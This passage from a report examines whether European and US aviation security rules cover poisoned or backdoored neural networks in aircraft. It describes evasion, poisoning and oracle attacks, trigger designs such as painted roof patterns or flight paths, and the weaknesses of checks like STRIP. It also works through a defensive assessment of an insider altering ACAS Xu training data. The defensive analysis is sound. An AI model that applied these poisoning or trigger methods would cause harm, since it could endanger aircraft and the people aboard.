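Both the European rule and the US proposal apply only to intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The FAA takes its definition of this term from RTCA's glossary. The definition covers human action that could affect the aircraft through "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or system interfaces. It includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming.

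On a narrow reading, a backdoor from an approved supplier falls outside this definition. The manufacturer authorised the supplier to provide the neural network and installed it through the normal process, so nobody gained unauthorised access. The FAA's examples of sources of vulnerabilities fit this reading, since they include maintenance laptops, airport networks, satellite links and USB devices, but not training data. The Honeywell special conditions likewise require protection against access by unauthorised sources outside the aircraft.

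A broader reading relies on the words "modification" and "malware". A manufacturer that orders a traffic detector has not authorised a hidden function that ignores certain aircraft. If one of the supplier's employees secretly changed the image labels, the supplier did not authorise the change either. The proposed US rule requires applicants to assess the risks from "all" such interactions and does not limit them to those after delivery. The FAA also expects the design to prevent malicious changes to the systems needed for safe flight.

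An assessor could also ignore how the backdoor got there and consider only how someone would trigger it. A false radio message that activates the backdoor is clearly an electronic interaction. A pattern painted on a roof might not be, and a drone flown along a particular path is arguably a physical attack. If the trigger is a place, nobody needs to interact with the aircraft during the flight. On this reading, whether the rules cover the backdoor would depend on its trigger, which the assessor doesn't know.

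EASA comes closest to giving an official answer. In its concept paper, it advises applicants to consider data poisoning when they assess a product's security risks, based on the 2020 rules. The advice doesn't limit who carries out the attack, so it seems to cover a dishonest supplier. The FAA's proposal does not mention training data.

The broader reading makes more sense, because under the narrower one the rules would cover malware loaded onto an aircraft at the gate but not identical malware installed at the factory. Still, an applicant shouldn't rely on interpretation, and can agree with the regulator at the start of a project that the security assessment will cover training data, weights and tools.

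### EASA's three security objectives

EASA's concept paper sets three objectives for the security of learned components. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety, including risks specific to machine learning. Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will reduce those risks. Under IS-03, the applicant shows that its protections work well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

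The paper names three attacks that applicants could consider under IS-01. The examples in the table apply them to the ACAS Xu prototype.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Finds small changes to the input that greatly change the output | Calculates false sensor readings that produce the wrong advisory |
| Poisoning | Alters data to change the model's behaviour in a chosen direction | Changes the scores in some of the training examples |
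| Oracle | Feeds the model chosen inputs and studies its outputs | Runs a stolen unit on a workbench to map where its advisories change |

EASA points out that an oracle attack threatens more than a company's trade secrets, because what the attacker learns can help them design an evasion or poisoning attack. None of these three kinds of attack clearly covers a compiler that adds a backdoor to a clean network, but EASA also refers applicants to a longer list of threats from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

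EASA says that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a learned component may weaken faster than that of conventional technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely even when an attack is new. This is a reason to use the monitors and backup controllers described earlier.

EASA suggests STRIP as one way of meeting IS-03, to check for poisoning before the model enters service. STRIP blends inputs and looks for suspiciously confident answers. It flags inputs that contain a trigger, so a check at that stage will find nothing if the testers' images don't contain the trigger. Running it on the training images would be more useful, because a poisoned example often does contain the trigger, but even then it would help only with camera networks.

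EASA's 2025 rule proposal does not strengthen these objectives, and in December 2025 EASA told the security committee that the proposal did not cover cybersecurity. EASA was considering adapting the security requirements to machine learning, and mentioned activities on the datasets used to build models. The second proposal would add requirements for organisations but was not expected to include any on information security.

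The proposed third issue of the concept paper widens the range of systems that need protection, but it is unclear whether EASA has also revised the security objectives. Adding reinforcement learning would justify revising them, because Issue 2 describes poisoning as altering data, while Rathbun and colleagues planted their backdoor by altering a simulator.

### How security was left out of the AI standard

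In February 2024 the US trade association AIA published *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*, written by staff from Boeing, GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman. The paper warned that the committee drafting ED-324/ARP6983 was addressing unintentional errors but not attacks, and urged it to include security in the first edition.

AIA argued that a standard that doesn't explain how to produce evidence of security could hold up certification, because regulators can't approve a system without that evidence. Existing documents, including DO-178C and DO-326A, may help protect the software on the aircraft, but AIA found that current guidance offered no protection against data poisoning. AIA wanted learning assurance to include safeguarding the training data, with stricter measures for more critical functions.

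The committee did not follow this advice. SAE International and EUROCAE confirmed in August 2025 that the first edition would leave out information security. A month earlier, the European half of the committee had approved a subgroup on the subject. The subgroup was still writing its charter and planned to begin by comparing existing guidance with what learned components need. By October 2026, EUROCAE had listed a separate report on information security concerns in AI-based systems, due on 31 December, the same day as ED-324.

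There are reasonable arguments for keeping security out of ED-324. DO-178C doesn't cover security either, aviation already has a committee for it, and adding a new subject to the draft could have delayed it by years. But the separation works less well for training data than for code. ED-324 will set out how developers should collect, label and check their data, so it would be the natural place to require signed records or a second labeller from a different company. If these requirements come later, developers may have to rebuild datasets that have already passed a safety review. The planned report is also an assessment of concerns, so it probably won't contain requirements that an auditor can check.

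For now, a developer could satisfy both ED-324 for safety and DO-326A for security without anyone checking for poisoned data. The safety assessors can leave poisoning to the security assessors, who concentrate on the aircraft's connections.

### What Part-IS requires of organisations

Part-IS, a set of EU information security regulations, comes closer to the places where poisoning would happen, since it applies to organisations rather than aircraft. Airports and the companies that design or produce aircraft and their parts have had to comply since 16 October 2025. Airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations have had to comply since February 2026.

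Each organisation must run an information security management system to identify and reduce the security risks in its own work that could affect aviation safety, and to prepare it to detect and respond to incidents. At a company that trains neural networks, the system should cover the server that stores the images, the accounts that labellers use and the computers that run the training. An outsider trying to alter labels would then have to get past access controls and avoid being logged.

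Part-IS offers less protection against an insider. A data engineer who is allowed to correct labels can also falsify them, and even a good management system might record the change but not flag it. An auditor checks how the company manages its risks, not whether a particular dataset is clean.

It also does not apply directly to many suppliers of data and models. A firm that holds an aviation design or production approval has to comply itself, but a labelling contractor or the publisher of pretrained weights usually holds no such approval. The supplier's customer then has to identify the risk and deal with it, typically through a contract.

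Developers often buy components off the shelf, and EASA told the committee that applicants justify the security of these components in very different ways. Some cite service history, which is useful evidence against ordinary faults but poor evidence against a backdoor, because a backdoor may never have been triggered. EASA considers it critical to have better guidance on off-the-shelf products, but as of December 2025 the committee had not set up a group to write it.

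Equipment makers can also get approval for a product separately from any aircraft. EASA said at the same meeting that security work on such a product is voluntary unless the technical standard for that type of equipment specifies a threat condition. It also acknowledged that suppliers who do the work struggle to get credit for it, because many security objectives apply to the whole aircraft. The supplier may therefore have little incentive to document the network's protections, even though it knows the most about how the network was trained.

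The United States had no equivalent of Part-IS in June 2025, when an FAA official said the agency would probably produce one. Under its charter, an FAA rulemaking committee on cybersecurity is to consider AI, machine learning and third-party providers. Its recommendations are due in December 2026.

### Assessing a poisoned dataset

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use networks like the ACAS Xu prototype on a large drone that shares airspace with airliners. A contractor converts the lookup table into training examples. The security team considers what would happen if one of the contractor's employees changed the scores for a narrow band of encounters, so that the networks learned to turn towards the other aircraft.

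The threat condition is a strong turn towards an airliner. It could cause a mid-air collision, so the team rates it catastrophic.

The team then considers how likely the attack is to succeed. Planting the backdoor is easy, since the employee already has the files and can alter the examples for all 45 networks as easily as for one. Using it is harder, because an accomplice would have to fly the exact approach that triggers it and doesn't control the drone's own speed, which is one of the inputs. The team might reasonably rate the attack as difficult but possible, which is still unacceptable when the outcome is catastrophic. The team should not lower the likelihood rating just because such encounters are rare in ordinary traffic.

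The table shows the protections the team might choose.

| Protection | What it stops | How to verify it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the lookup table independently and compare every training example with it | Any altered example | Secretly alter some examples and see whether the comparison finds them | A mistake or sabotage in the model behind both tables |
| Sign the checked files and train only from those | A switch after the comparison | Try to start training with an unsigned file | Someone who has stolen the signing key |
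| Run each finished network on every grid point | Wrong advisories at grid points, however they got there | Test it on a network with a known fault | A backdoor between grid points |
| Monitor the aircraft's path in flight | Turns that would bring the aircraft too close | Simulate encounters with a deliberately faulty network | False position data |

The comparison in the first row provides most of the protection, so it should get the highest security assurance level (SAL). The tool that performs it could have a much lower tool qualification level, because it only checks data and puts nothing into the aircraft. The team therefore has to make sure that the SAL, rather than the qualification level, determines how carefully the tool is protected from tampering. The tool's developers should not use any of the contractor's software.

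A separate group could test the comparison by secretly altering 59 examples. If the process missed 5% of such changes, it would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 59. An exact comparison should find every difference, so even one miss would be alarming and would probably mean that some files never went through the check. The test would not show whether the process catches kinds of tampering that the group didn't try.

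After these steps, most of the remaining risk is in the original decision model, which is conventional software that engineers can read and review. This strong case depends on the lookup table.

A camera network has no such table. Suppose an employee has deliberately mislabelled 250 images in a million, and a second company relabels 1% of the images without seeing the first labels. Its sample of 10,000 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the sabotaged images, and would include two or three on average. But if the original labellers also make honest mistakes on 1% of images, the sample will contain about 100 honest mistakes as well. The sabotage would be very easy to miss unless someone noticed that the sabotaged images had a feature in common. The team could claim little credit for this check, so it would need to have every image relabelled or rely much more on an independent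 sensor or monitor.

### Flaws found after certification

If someone discovers a flaw once the aircraft is in service, the company that holds the design approval has the main duty to act. European rules require it to collect and investigate reports of problems and to tell EASA about any potential unsafe condition. If EASA decides the condition is unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive that sets out what operators must do and how quickly. Part-IS also requires approved organisations, including airlines and maintenance companies, to report incidents and vulnerabilities that pose a significant risk to aviation safety.

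For learned components, EASA also wants applicants to decide in advance which data the aircraft will record and which results should prompt an investigation. The recorded data can show that a network is gradually getting worse as conditions change. A dormant backdoor produces no such trend, so the first warning of one is more likely to come from a researcher who examines the weights or a supplier who discovers a dishonest employee.

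Regulators can act on a security weakness before anyone exploits it. In January 2025 Transport Canada ordered operators of certain Bombardier business jets to fit locks on network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), which mentions no actual attack, reports that the FAA sent the same order directly to US owners in July 2025 and extended it to everyone in February 2026. The order affected 1,313 aircraft registered in the United States, at an estimated $887 each, and operators had until 4 September 2026 to comply.

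This is a useful precedent, but a lock is much simpler to install than a new neural network. Even so, almost 20 months passed between the Canadian order and the US deadline. If a published flaw affected a network that could steer an aircraft into danger, operators would probably have to switch the network off or restrict its use while the developer prepared a replacement.

Investigators have to find out where the flaw entered before the developer retrains the component, because if it came from poisoned data, training again on the same data would put it back. The developer can then train a new version on data from sources it trusts, repeat the safety and security assessments, and apply for approval of the change.

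ED-202B's questionnaire is meant to help developers decide how much of the security assessment to repeat. An FAA official said in June 2025 that the agency applies its special conditions when a change affects the aircraft and creates new entry points. A retrained network may have the same connections to other systems as the old one, so a reviewer who looks only for new entry points could conclude that nothing relevant has changed. For a learned component, reviewers should also check whether the training data, the starting weights, the tools or the people with access to them have changed.

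Installing the corrected network after approval also has security weaknesses. Manufacturers have begun to sign the software they send to airlines, but in June 2025 the committee was still discussing the need for a common tool to check the signatures. Some older avionics units can't check signatures, so the airline has to do it on the ground before loading the software. In September the committee identified a gap in the security requirements for the devices airlines use to load software onto aircraft. An attacker who controlled one of these devices might be able to replace the corrected network with a tampered one.
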